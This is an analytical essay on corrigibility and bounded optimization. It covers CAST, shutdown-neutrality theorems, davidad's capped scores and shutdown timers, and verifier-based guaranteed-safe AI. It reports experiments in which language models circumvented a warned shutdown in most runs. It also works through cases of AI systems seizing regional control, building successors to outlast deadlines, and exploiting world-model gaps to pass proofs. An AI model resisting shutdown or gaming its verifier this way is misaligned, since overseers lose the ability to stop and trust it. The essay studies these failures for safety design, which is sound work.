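*0. CAST*, the opening post of a 2024 series by MIRI researcher Max Harms, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. (CAST stands for "Corrigibility as Singular Target".) A system that also has another goal, such as curing cancer, has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and those reasons work against corrigibility. Harms wanted a system whose only aim is that a particular person, the "principal", can understand and correct it. Such a system would protect itself only for the principal's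 sake, and would stop when the principal ordered it to. Harms claimed that obedience, conservatism, low impact, transparency and willingness to shut down all follow from this aim, so they don't have to be specified separately.

Harms also reviewed Yudkowsky's list item by item. He accepted mild optimization almost without comment and wondered how conservatism differed from it. He rejected behaviorism because a system that can't model its principal's wishes can't defer to them. He also disagreed about bounded tasks. He wrote that being corrigible is itself an unbounded task, and he saw nothing wrong with a corrigible system guarding a tomb indefinitely if something else kept its impact low. He and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the last item, a general understanding of corrigibility, which Harms thought was simple enough to be the best target even for designers short of time.

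Harms's goal does imply mildness in the tasks the principal assigns. An extreme plan is hard to understand and reverse, so it leaves the principal less able to correct mistakes. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) illustrates this with an order to maximize a company's profits. The ideal system asks about the timescale and the permitted methods, and promises that the principal can change or halt the objective at any time. In another example, a system that uses more resources than it needs could cut its consumption to 80% with no significant drawback, or to 45% if it became "sluggish and stupid". It stops at 80%, because being responsive also helps the principal, and it checks that choice with the principal.

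This restraint does not extend to the goal itself. Potham and Harms describe a utility function that the system maximizes by empowering its principal, and there is nearly always some way to give a person a little more power, such as making them richer, better informed or safer from rivals. Harms could reply that a truly corrigible system would see going this far as a likely mistake and ask first. That works if the system has exactly the concept of corrigibility Harms intends, but if its concept is slightly wrong, the system will exploit the error when it searches hard for the most "corrigible" outcome.

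Harms's own formal measure shows how bad this can be. He defined a person's power, roughly, as how much better the world turns out by a given set of values when the person's actions express those values than when their actions express others. In a simplified form,

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big].$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn at random, and $f$ is the AI's policy. It takes the person's real values as its first input and the values their actions express as its second, and it outputs an outcome. If the AI ignores the person's actions, the two terms are equal and the person has no power.

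Suppose the person prefers either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and a ruined world −100. An AI that always serves what the person asks for scores 0.5, because the two terms differ by 1 when $v$ and $v'$ differ, which is half the time. An AI that serves the requested drink when the request conflicts with the person's real taste, and ruins the world when it matches, scores 50.5. The terms still cancel when $v$ and $v'$ are the same, but when they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −100, a difference of 101. People usually ask for the drink they want, so this AI would usually ruin the world.

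Harms acknowledged the flaw in 2025. No other researcher who had read his series seemed to have noticed it. The simplest repair is to delete the subtracted term, but he pointed out that without it the system might gather power until it learned what an ambiguous request meant. He recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale. Mild optimization would have offered some protection. If the designers had asked for a score of only 0.4, the obedient policy would have passed, and a search that began with ordinary policies would have stopped at it.

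The flaw also affects the research plan that Potham and Harms published in June 2025, before Harms announced the flaw. One of their proposed training methods rewards a system for scoring high on a formal measure of corrigibility, for which they cite Harms's 2024 work. The paper proposes tests on models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters but reports no experiments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin later that year, Harms called the CAST plan "extremely dangerous" and said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

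### Random choice and ranked scores in recent theorems

Two recent lines of work try to prove that an agent will accept shutdown. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, showed in 2024 why this is difficult. His theorem uses six assumptions, one of which is that the agent cares about results and not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, even if interfering only cuts the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.9%. A satisficer might accept either option, so the theorem requires an agent that acts on every preference, however slight.

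Thornley's remedy limits what the agent has preferences about. It may prefer one two-hour future to another, but never a five-hour future to a two-hour one. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Their measure of neutrality is

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l \mid \pi),$$

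which is highest when the agent makes every possible length $l$ equally likely. Their measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An ordinary maximizer always extends the game, collects ten coins and has a neutrality of 0. A neutral agent extends it half the time, so it averages 5.5 coins and has a neutrality of 1. Thorstad objects that the cost of neutrality grows without limit as the long game gets richer, and he doubts that the danger justifies it. (With only two lengths, the neutral agent still collects at least half as much as the maximizer.)

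Thornley's design limits optimization only in the choice between lengths, which the agent makes at random. If the agent picked the best length instead, it would always extend the game, and the argument that it has no reason to avoid shutdown would fail. Within each length, the agent still maximizes as hard as it can, so a neutral broom with an hour to work would spend the hour making ever more certain that the cauldron was full. The design therefore makes a system easier to shut down without making it mild.

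Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the maximizer and changes its score. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds up five scores with decreasing weights:

| Score | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for human approval | −1 or +1 | 10 |
| Keeping the off-switch usable | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or +1 | 6 |
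| Low impact | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| The task | −$B$ to $B$ | 1 |

The example weights satisfy his conditions when $B = 1$ and the remaining constant in them has its most favourable value. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points on the first row. The truth, impact and task scores could offset this loss, but they can change the total by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so waiting always scores higher. If the task could be worth up to 10 points either way, those scores could change the total by 37, and ignoring the human might score higher. The proof therefore depends on the cap on task reward, which is much like Yudkowsky's principle of bounded utilities.

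Nayebi's guarantee, however, is weaker when the agent searches less thoroughly. His first theorem covers only agents that find the best policy. His second covers imperfect agents, but its upper bound on the probability of failure rises in proportion to how far the planner falls short of the best policy. With the weights above, a planner that scores one point below the maximum of 17 has no guarantee, because the bound exceeds 100%. Designers could still let the system settle for an adequate result on the task, as long as it fully maximizes the four safety scores.

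That leaves the safety scores exposed to a full-strength search, and Nayebi handles this with an assumption about their accuracy. His abstract describes scores learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a small error in every possible history. An error of 100 in one history out of a billion adds only 0.00001 to the mean-squared error, but a strong search tends to find such errors. If the stricter assumption held, there would be no such errors to find and no need for mildness, but nobody knows how to train a model to that standard.

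Nayebi's theorem for longer interactions also relies on myopia, though this is not obvious from its wording. It requires the smallest safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one round later, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by $B$. That margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while his other conditions make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times the fourth weight, so $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be below 1/9, and $\gamma$ below 0.1. The theorem covers only agents for which a reward two rounds away counts less than a hundredth as much as one now. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because both sides of the inequality grow together. Even for such agents, the theorem multiplies the effect of any error by more than a billion over ten rounds. As stated, it applies little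 to agents that plan ahead.

### Resisting shutdown without maximizing anything

Experiments on language models suggest that how hard a system optimizes is not the main reason it resists shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%, but it dropped to 2% when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

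A satisficer whose task is to solve every problem would have the same reason to continue as the mild broom facing a likely shutdown. Clearer instructions reduced the models' resistance to shutdown without changing how hard they searched. The evidence is limited, since the task was harmless and these models are no longer the most capable.

Thorstad argues that maximizing might itself lead an agent to accept shutdown. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences should take that evidence into account. This argument depends on the agent caring enough about those preferences and drawing the right conclusion from the request.

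A system can therefore be corrigible in the narrow sense of accepting correction and shutdown without optimizing mildly, and vice versa. Harms's broader version of corrigibility makes the system mild in individual tasks but not in its pursuit of corrigibility itself. Mildness in that pursuit is essential unless the system has an exact definition of corrigibility, and Harms's formula looked right to its readers for about a year before an error was found.

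## Capped scores and deadlines in the open agency architecture

Whereas Harms and Nayebi both changed what a system values, David "davidad" Dalrymple, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), limited how much a system can gain from pursuing a goal, and for how long. In his plan, people and AI assistants first build a world model, an explicit mathematical model of how the world behaves, and agree on which outcomes are unacceptable. A powerful AI then searches for a controller, the policy that will choose actions in the real world. The controller leaves its secure computing environment only with a proof that it meets the specification.

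davidad did not want to weaken the AI that does the searching. He wanted to contain its power and restrict what people use it for. Its main use would be to prevent a catastrophe while humanity works out a fuller account of what it values, and it might also do a few limited jobs, such as supplying clean water. He put the chance of the plan working in time at only about 30%, and in 2024 he called the 2022 draft largely outdated. By then he was turning the plan into a research programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder.

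*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023) sets out rules for scoring a controller. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* classifies research agendas by the problems on that list.

### Five conditions on the score

davidad asks for a task so bounded that a search can find the plan that really does maximize the score. Yudkowsky's system stops at the first adequate plan. davidad's search runs to the end, and five conditions on the score are supposed to make the winning plan a modest one.

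The performance metric must have an upper and a lower limit, or be yes-or-no. If the job is to keep a town supplied with clean water for a week, a score that counts litres would reward flooding the town, whereas "every household had clean water all week" is worth 1 or 0. The lower limit works like Yudkowsky's bounded utilities. A yes-or-no metric treats all failures alike, so once one street has run dry, the score gives the controller no reason to keep the other streets supplied.

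The metric must also apply to the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions. Otherwise, davidad wrote, the ends may always justify the means. For example, a plan that drains a village's reservoir on Monday and refills it by Sunday ends in the same state as a plan that leaves the reservoir alone. A metric over the whole week can score the two plans differently, but only if someone has written it to penalize draining reservoirs.

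The third condition is a cap on the score, which davidad would set at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. Without a cap, the score would equal the probability of success and would always reward gaining power, just as Mickey's broom gained from every extra bucket. Arbital's threshold of 0.95 for the broom used much the same idea.

A capped score doesn't rule out drastic plans, and the easiest plan to find may involve seizing far more control than the job needs. davidad therefore adds a penalty for divergence from the status quo, meaning the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted.

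As a side effect, the penalty gives the AI a reason to control things that have nothing to do with its task, so that they match the expected status quo. davidad's last condition is meant to remove that reason. It requires the world model to have a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions, meaning it gives a range of possibilities without assigning them single probabilities. He argued that the best way to limit the worst-case divergence from the status quo is then to leave people alone.

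### The tie between a modest plan and a takeover

davidad stated these conditions in words. The simplest formula that combines the cap and the penalty is

$$S(\pi) = \min\{P(\pi),\ 0.98\} - \lambda D(\pi),$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds, $D(\pi)$ is its divergence from the status quo, and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of divergence. Suppose the controller can repair the town's treatment plant, or can take over the region's power grid, reservoirs and roads so that no blackout or strike interrupts the supply. The figures below are invented, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

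| Plan | Chance of success | Divergence | Capped score | Capped score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the plant | 98.5% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.979 |
| Take over the region | 99.99% | 50 | 0.98 | 0.930 |

With the cap alone, the repair and the takeover tie at 0.98. A maximizer can return any plan with the top score, so the result may depend on which plan the search reaches first.

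The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the repair, and the cap makes the penalty much easier to set. Without the cap, the takeover's score is 0.0149 higher, so the penalty prevents it only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.0003. With the cap, any $\lambda$ above zero is enough, so designers don't need to know how much probability of success a unit of divergence is worth.

The cap works only if a modest plan can reach it. Suppose the plant is old and the repair succeeds 90% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the repair now scores 0.899 and the takeover still scores 0.930, so the takeover wins. The repair wins only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.0016, so the designers again have to guess the right value. If they treat 98% as a requirement, only the takeover passes. Lowering the cap to 90% restores the tie, but to choose that number they must already know what ordinary plans can achieve. Quantilizers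 have the same problem with hard tasks.

A very high $\lambda$ causes the opposite failure. Above 0.98, doing nothing beats even the 98.5% repair. davidad thinks this kind of paralysis is the most likely way for the approach to fail. He thinks designers could still specify some ambitious jobs without causing it, such as building robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only from a script. He concedes that such jobs may not be enough to end the period of greatest risk from AI.

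The 98% figure is also reasonable for a water supply but less suited to davidad's own example of a yes-or-no metric, which is whether a catastrophe occurred. If each week-long plan had a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a year without one would be about 35%. Elsewhere davidad gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk, which would put the cap for a week-long plan near 99.998%.

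Fewer modest plans can reach a cap that high. If wars and pandemics already make the world riskier than the cap allows, no modest plan can reach it, and the score rewards taking control. As a partial remedy, the 2022 draft proposes an initial period, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, in which the score would count only the difference that the AI's own actions make to the safety measures.

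### How to define divergence

The search optimizes at full strength despite the cap. Once a plan reaches 98%, the search can improve its score only by reducing divergence. It will therefore find any flaw in the measure of divergence, just as Yudkowsky's broom, without mild optimization, would find flaws in its impact penalty.

The argument about Knightian uncertainty shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose the town usually holds a market on Wednesdays but sometimes cancels it. Let $h$ stand for the choices people would make if left alone, $\tau(\pi, h)$ for the resulting course of events under policy $\pi$, and $\varnothing$ for the status quo. One definition that fits davidad's argument is

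$$D(\pi) = \max_h\ d\big(\tau(\pi,h),\ \tau(\varnothing,h)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how different two courses of events are. If the AI doesn't interfere with the market, people make the same choice with and without it, so the market adds nothing to the divergence whatever $h$ is. If the AI forces the market to go ahead, the two worlds differ whenever people would have cancelled it. Leaving people alone gives the lowest maximum, as davidad claimed.

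But this holds only because the formula compares the two worlds under the same $h$. If the penalty instead compared events with one fixed forecast in which the market takes place, the worst-case divergence would be large, because people left alone might cancel the market. The AI could bring the divergence to zero by forcing them to hold it, so Knightian uncertainty would strengthen the incentive to control people.

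A commenter on davidad's list questioned the definition, worried about "memetic warfare", in which AI-generated arguments leave people effectively insane. davidad replied that the AI doing the search would make no arguments about what is right. It would only submit a controller, usually a much smaller network, and argue that the controller meets the specification. He expected the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour to steer the search away from propaganda. Someone could still misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how the human nervous system responds to language, but he considered that a separate problem.

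The commenter then asked how he would define divergence. Anything useful the AI does will have butterfly effects on people's lives, so the definition has to allow those effects but exclude propaganda. Another participant answered that a short deadline would make a plan less likely to involve changing people's values. That may be true, but the designers would still have to decide what the penalty should measure.

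In a separate discussion, davidad described a more specific objective. It starts with the futures that are possible under the world model, keeps only those in which the goal comes about, and selects the policy whose results diverge least from that set. Because the baseline already includes the goal, achieving it is not penalized. With the status quo as the baseline, bringing clean water to a town that has never had it would itself be penalized as a divergence.

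davidad's purpose was to discourage "lock-in", where a system fixes the future on one path that it considers least harmful. Suppose that in the futures with clean water, three unrelated yes-or-no matters could each go either way with equal probability. A policy that settles all three in advance diverges by three bits, measured by KL divergence, while a policy that leaves them open diverges by zero.

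This objective is also close to quantilization, although davidad didn't claim a quantilizer's guarantee for it. If the town would get clean water in 20% of ordinary futures, dropping the other 80% makes each remaining future five times as likely. A policy that matched this distribution exactly would do at most five times the expected harm of ordinary futures. A policy that only approximated it could lose that guarantee, for the reason Kwa and colleagues gave about KL penalties.

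### The shutdown timer

Davidad proposed a timer instead of an off-switch. The system earns no reward for anything that happens after a deadline, and it loses reward if it is still running then.

Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each with a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the system hasn't shut down when the time is up, it pays

$$C \cdot T \cdot (r_{\max} - r_{\min}), \qquad C > 1.$$

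An optimal agent then shuts down on time with probability at least $1 - 1/C$, if some available policy is certain to do so. For example, suppose a laundry robot has ten minutes, can score between 0 and 1 point per minute, and has $C = 100$. Running late subtracts 1,000 points. A plan with a 2% chance of running late therefore loses 20 points on average, more than the 10 the robot could gain by folding perfectly, so it would do better to fold nothing and shut down.

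A clock is easier to make safe than an off switch because its timing doesn't depend on anybody's decision. The robot has nobody to persuade or obstruct, and tampering with the clock would only lead it to incur the penalty in its reward function. The deadline also limits how much power is worth acquiring. An agent with no deadline may find it worthwhile to take over the world to avoid a tiny risk of shutdown, because shutdown would lose it everything it could ever gain. A robot with a ten-minute deadline has no reason to start a takeover that needs at least a day.

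The timer provides very little corrigibility because the operators have no say until the time is up. If the robot can secure itself against interference in two minutes, doing so is worthwhile when it estimates the chance of an early shutdown at more than 20%. davidad agreed with a commenter that "bounded optimisation" was probably a better label for the timer than "corrigibility".

Wentworth pointed out that another agent with no deadline might help the robot fold the laundry now in return for resources later, and the robot could build a long-lasting successor to repay it. davidad accepted this and added that a system trained to imitate people might also pick up their long-term plans.

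A more basic difficulty is that the robot can never be entirely sure it will shut down, so it has a reason to take precautions, perhaps by building something that outlasts it and makes sure it is off. A larger $C$ tightens the guarantee but makes those precautions more valuable. At $C = 100$, cutting the chance of running late by 0.1 percentage points is worth as much as a minute of perfect folding.

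davidad guessed that with a moderate $C$ the gain would not cover the cost of building a successor. The commenter replied that an agent with its task done and half a day left doesn't relax, and will collect whatever scraps of expected reward remain. davidad thought that combining the timer with satisficing would probably help, perhaps with a rule that the system should use as little energy as possible once its reward can't go any higher. So the timer limits how long the system optimizes, and it works better if something else limits how hard the system optimizes in that time.

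### Week-long and minute-long policies

A deadline protects people only if it is short compared with the time it takes to do serious damage. The 2022 draft suggested that the top-level policy might run for decades, which is plenty of time to seize power and use it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that davidad proofread, gave a week as the example. davidad acknowledged the general problem that any combination of abilities and time that is enough to save the world is also enough to take control of it.

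Kolly and Segerie describe a top-level policy that runs for a week and writes reward functions for narrow agents. The policy works at a high level and needs no cameras or other sensors. The narrow agents train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world, then do jobs such as moving a robot arm, writing code or talking to a patient. Each has about a minute, after which its reward turns negative unless it has begun to shut down gracefully. If the week goes badly, the operators can delete the top-level policy and return to the planning stage. The narrow agents' short deadlines don't limit what the top-level policy can achieve over the week by launching many of them in sequence.

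They list five further limits, which the water example can illustrate:

- A spatial limit would confine a policy to the treatment plant.
- A limit on its role would let it issue work orders without operating the pumps.
- A limit on complexity would pass detailed work, such as reading camera images, to smaller policies.
- A limit on influence would require several policies to agree before anything happens, much as airliners carry redundant flight computers.
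- A limit on ambition would make the policy respect the boundaries of people and other existing entities.

All five restrict what a finished policy may do, but not how many candidates the AI compares to find it. In Yudkowsky's list, mild optimization applies to that search.

The limit on ambition comes closest to a general rule against harm. As davidad defines it, an AI breaches a person's boundary if its actions leave a simple model of that person less accurate than it would otherwise have been. The model treats the person as someone who perceives, decides and moves about in the usual ways. Ordinary speech and offers of resources that the person can refuse don't breach the boundary. Pouring concrete around someone so that they can't walk to the next street probably does. But if the person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete doesn't make the model less accurate, so it doesn't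 count. He named advertising as a weak point, since familiar kinds of manipulation are already part of normal life. He suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all as one remedy.

Boundaries also limit what the plan can do for people. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad thought the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary that the AI must not cross.

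There is little evidence that any of this works in practice. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie suggested testing time-bounded rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning and building a toy version of the world model in the style of *Super Mario*. In a review about two years later, one of them reported that the toy version didn't exist, and called the lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. ARIA later asked for a video-game demonstration in a call for funding applications.

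A commenter on the 2022 draft also wanted a small example where only policies that optimize in some new, milder way pass the proof. davidad agreed this should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate.

### Aiming for a value instead of a minimum

A capped score treats every probability above 98% alike. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed "aspiration-based" agents that have no reason to exceed the target, because they try to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* a given value. A satisficer told to obtain at least three apples is allowed to obtain as many as possible, while an agent that aspires to an average of three is not.

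The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. It can meet an aspiration if and only if the aspiration lies between the two. The agent could hit it exactly by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the policies that minimize and maximize the total, but Heitzig and colleagues show why this would be terrible. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

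Their algorithm uses less extreme actions. At each step, the agent assigns each action it considers an aspiration as close to the current one as that action allows. It picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and another whose aspiration is no lower, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average aspiration equal the current one. After seeing the result, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position within the range now possible.

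In their example, the agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take the bus, which gets there in time two times out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose it aspires to three apples and takes the bus. Its possible averages then run from 2 to 4 apples, and 3 is halfway. If it arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, so its aspiration moves to the new halfway point, 4.5, and it tosses a fair coin to choose between one pack and two. It ends up with zero, three or six apples, each a third of the time, for an average of three.

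Walking to the market and buying one pack gives exactly three apples every time. Both plans meet the aspiration, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either. Heitzig and colleagues see this freedom as the main advantage of the design. Maximizing usually leaves one or very few acceptable policies, while an aspiration leaves a large set from which designers can choose by other criteria, such as low impact or a less variable total.

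Much of the safety depends on those criteria, as it does on the divergence penalty in davidad's design. If the water controller's target is a success probability of exactly 98%, it can meet that target by carrying out the repair 99.5% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, or by taking over the region 98% of the time and doing nothing otherwise. An exact target removes the reason to seek more power for extra certainty, but it doesn't exclude a plan that already involves too much power.

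The proof that the agent meets its aspiration also assumes that its world model predicts correctly. If the bus actually arrives in time on only half of occasions, the same agent averages 2.25 apples and cannot know in advance that it will miss its target.

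## Verification against a world model: what carries the guarantee in guaranteed-safe AI

Both davidad's capped score and Heitzig's exact target depend on a world model that predicts what a plan will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which davidad wrote with sixteen co-authors, builds a general framework around that dependence. It defines a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative mathematical guarantee of safety. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had each proposed a research agenda of this kind.

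### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes that value, or a bound on it, and supplies evidence that outsiders can audit. The policy passes if the result lies in a permissible set, for example at or above 0.9999.

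Dalrymple and colleagues graded the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Causal models, perhaps machine-made, that experts audit in full | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
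| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | None | An automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Verifiers are graded on eleven levels, and strong guarantees require one of the top three, which ordinary testing doesn't reach. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A formal proof is useful even if nobody can follow it, because a checker with a few hundred lines of human-written code can confirm it is valid.

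The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not limit how hard the AI optimizes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about how developers produced the AI and how they contain it. If the verifier shows that the output meets the specification in the world model, the guarantee holds, even if the AI is uninterpretable.

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal comes closest to mild optimization in a footnote, which requires the specification to have an upper limit that an AI should be able to satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". An upper limit alone doesn't achieve this, as the example of Mickey's broom showed. The pressure disappears only if all values in the permissible set count as equally good. The verifier then acts as a satisficer that accepts every policy above the threshold, while the system proposing the policies may be a maximizer.

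To stop extreme plans from passing verification, designers have to write the unacceptable effects of such plans into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law and warn that the specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI has strong planning abilities. They treat a deadline, one of davidad's own conditions, as an optional way to make verification easier.

### The gatekeeper workflow

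Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of ARIA's programme, turned the framework into a sequence of steps that he called a "gatekeeper":

1. People and AI models of roughly human ability write the world model and the specification. Human reviewers audit every change.
2. A more powerful AI, possibly far beyond human ability, trains a controller with a form of reinforcement learning that favours networks that are easy to verify.
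3. AI models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and write it up as a certificate.
4. A simple checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the certificate. The operators deploy the controller only if it passes.

The certificate has to establish a statement of the form

$$\text{for every } C \in I:\quad \Pr(\text{unsafe course of events} \mid C) \le p,$$

where $I$ is a family of plausible starting conditions. An ordinary evaluation estimates an average over a sample of questions. Suppose a controller behaves well except in one starting condition in 100,000, where it always causes harm. Its average rate of harm is one in 100,000, and a test of 10,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. The requirement for every $C$ rejects this controller if the bad condition is in $I$. It would also reject an AI that behaves well only when it recognizes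 a test, provided that $I$ includes the conditions in which it misbehaves.

As an example of a specification, Dalrymple limits the harm that the AI adds. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\Pr_{\omega}\big(\text{someone is harmed under the AI, and would not be if the AI did nothing}\big) < \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

$\omega$ stands for everything that the AI doesn't control. It has the same value on both sides of the comparison, so if a storm would have injured someone anyway, the injury doesn't count against the AI. The limit treats harm to one person and harm to a million people alike. It applies to each deployment, so if 1,000 towns each ran a new controller every week and each controller had a risk at the limit, harm would occur about five times a year.

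### A maximizer that passes

A small example shows what the proof depends on. Suppose a town's reservoir holds 30 units of water and never overflows. Each day the level rises by one unit with probability 0.7 and otherwise falls by one, and people are harmed if it ever reaches zero. On the first day the controller may sell some of the water, and its task score is the amount it sells.

One kind of certificate is a function $V$ of the water level with three properties. It is never negative, it is at least 1 wherever people come to harm, and its expected value tomorrow is never higher than its value today. Since $V$ can't rise on average, and every run that ends in harm has a value of at least 1 at that point, the probability of harm is at most the starting value of $V$. For the reservoir,

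$$V(x) = (3/7)^x$$

has all three properties, because $0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{7}{3} = 1$. With 11 units left after the sale, the probability of ever running dry is at most 0.00009, which is within the limit of 0.0001. With 10 units left the bound is 0.0002, and the controller fails. If the controller sells nothing, the reservoir runs dry about once in 100 billion runs, so nearly all the risk is the AI's doing.

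A maximizer therefore sells exactly 19 units. The table compares it with a modest controller that sells five, first with the refill chance that the model assumes and then with a real refill chance of 0.6:

| Controller | Units sold | Units left | Chance of running dry in the model | Chance if refills are rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 5 | 25 | Below 0.0000001% | 0.004% |
| Maximizer | 19 | 11 | 0.009% | 1.2% |

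If the model and specification are right, the maximizer is as safe as the designers asked for. The proof doesn't use the controller's score or how the controller was found, and the quantilizer proof doesn't use the score either. The guarantee doesn't need a limit on optimization, which would reduce the amount of water sold and make the town safer than the specification requires.

If refills are rarer than the model assumes, the maximizer exceeds the limit more than a hundredfold, while the modest controller still meets it. The two controllers' certificates are equally valid, but the maximizer used up the safety margin because doing so increased its objective value.

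The certificate can be written by hand here because the state is a single number. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, doubts that anyone can find such a closed-form proof for a neural network that controls a power grid. She proposes neural certificates, in which a second network learns a function like $V$. The difficult search happens during training, and checking the result takes much less computation. Her thesis gives no example of a certified neural controller on that scale. The practical success it cites is in conventional software, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people.

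### Gaps in the model

The reservoir result can be put more generally. If the certificate shows that the harm probability is at most $p$ in the model, the real probability is at most

$$p + e(\pi),$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the amount by which the model understates the risk of policy $\pi$. Designers can estimate the average of $e$ by comparing the model with what happens under ordinary controllers. The guarantee needs a limit on $e$ for the one controller that the search returns, and a hard search favours controllers whose risks the model understates, because those can score higher and still pass.

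Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a controller that acts once a minute for a week, $n$ is 10,080. Keeping the bound on the probability of failure below one in 10,000 would then require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100 million. This limit on $\varepsilon$ must also hold in the situations that the policy brings about, and an extreme policy brings about situations in which nobody has tested the model.

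Attackers have already exploited gaps of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers broke into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which were outside the model used in the software proofs.

How well a search can exploit such gaps depends partly on what the searching AI has learned. In davidad's 2022 draft, the AI that searches for a policy learns only from the world model, so it can't deliberately exploit something the model omits, although it may do so by accident. The 2024 workflow starts from a large pre-trained model that was trained on text about droughts, corroded pipes and much else, so it may have learned of a danger that the reviewers left out of the world model. The 2024 paper proposes isolating the AI that searches for proofs by training it only on mathematics and computer science, but the AI that trains the controller also needs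 a similar restriction.

Gaps in the world model matter more when the verifier is used in training. One method in Dalrymple's thesis feeds the verifier's counterexamples back into training so that the controller learns to pass. Yudkowsky's list forbids this kind of feedback between questioner and planner. The feedback is less dangerous with a sound proof checker, which never accepts a false proof, no matter how often the AI tries. But a controller that exploits a gap in the model can pass with a valid proof, so each round of feedback removes only the harmful controllers whose harm shows up in the model.

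The operators could also watch for signs that the model is wrong while the controller is running, and switch to a backup controller if they find any. Dalrymple describes a version in which a verifier checks, before every action, that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state. This would help with many failures, but not with the reservoir. The check before the sale relies on the same incorrect model, under which 11 units are enough. The operators would need roughly 100 days of observation to tell a refill chance of 0.6 from one of 0.7, and the water runs out before then.

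### Gaps in the specification

An accurate model doesn't help if the specification leaves out something that matters. The example specification has such a gap if it is read literally and has no deadline. Suppose the refill chance is 0.5 and the model has this right. The reservoir will then eventually run dry and harm everyone in the town even if the AI does nothing, so the specification counts no harm from selling all 30 units on the first day. A mild controller might still sell five, but a maximizer would sell everything and pass verification. A deadline would fix this case by limiting the comparison to harm within the period.

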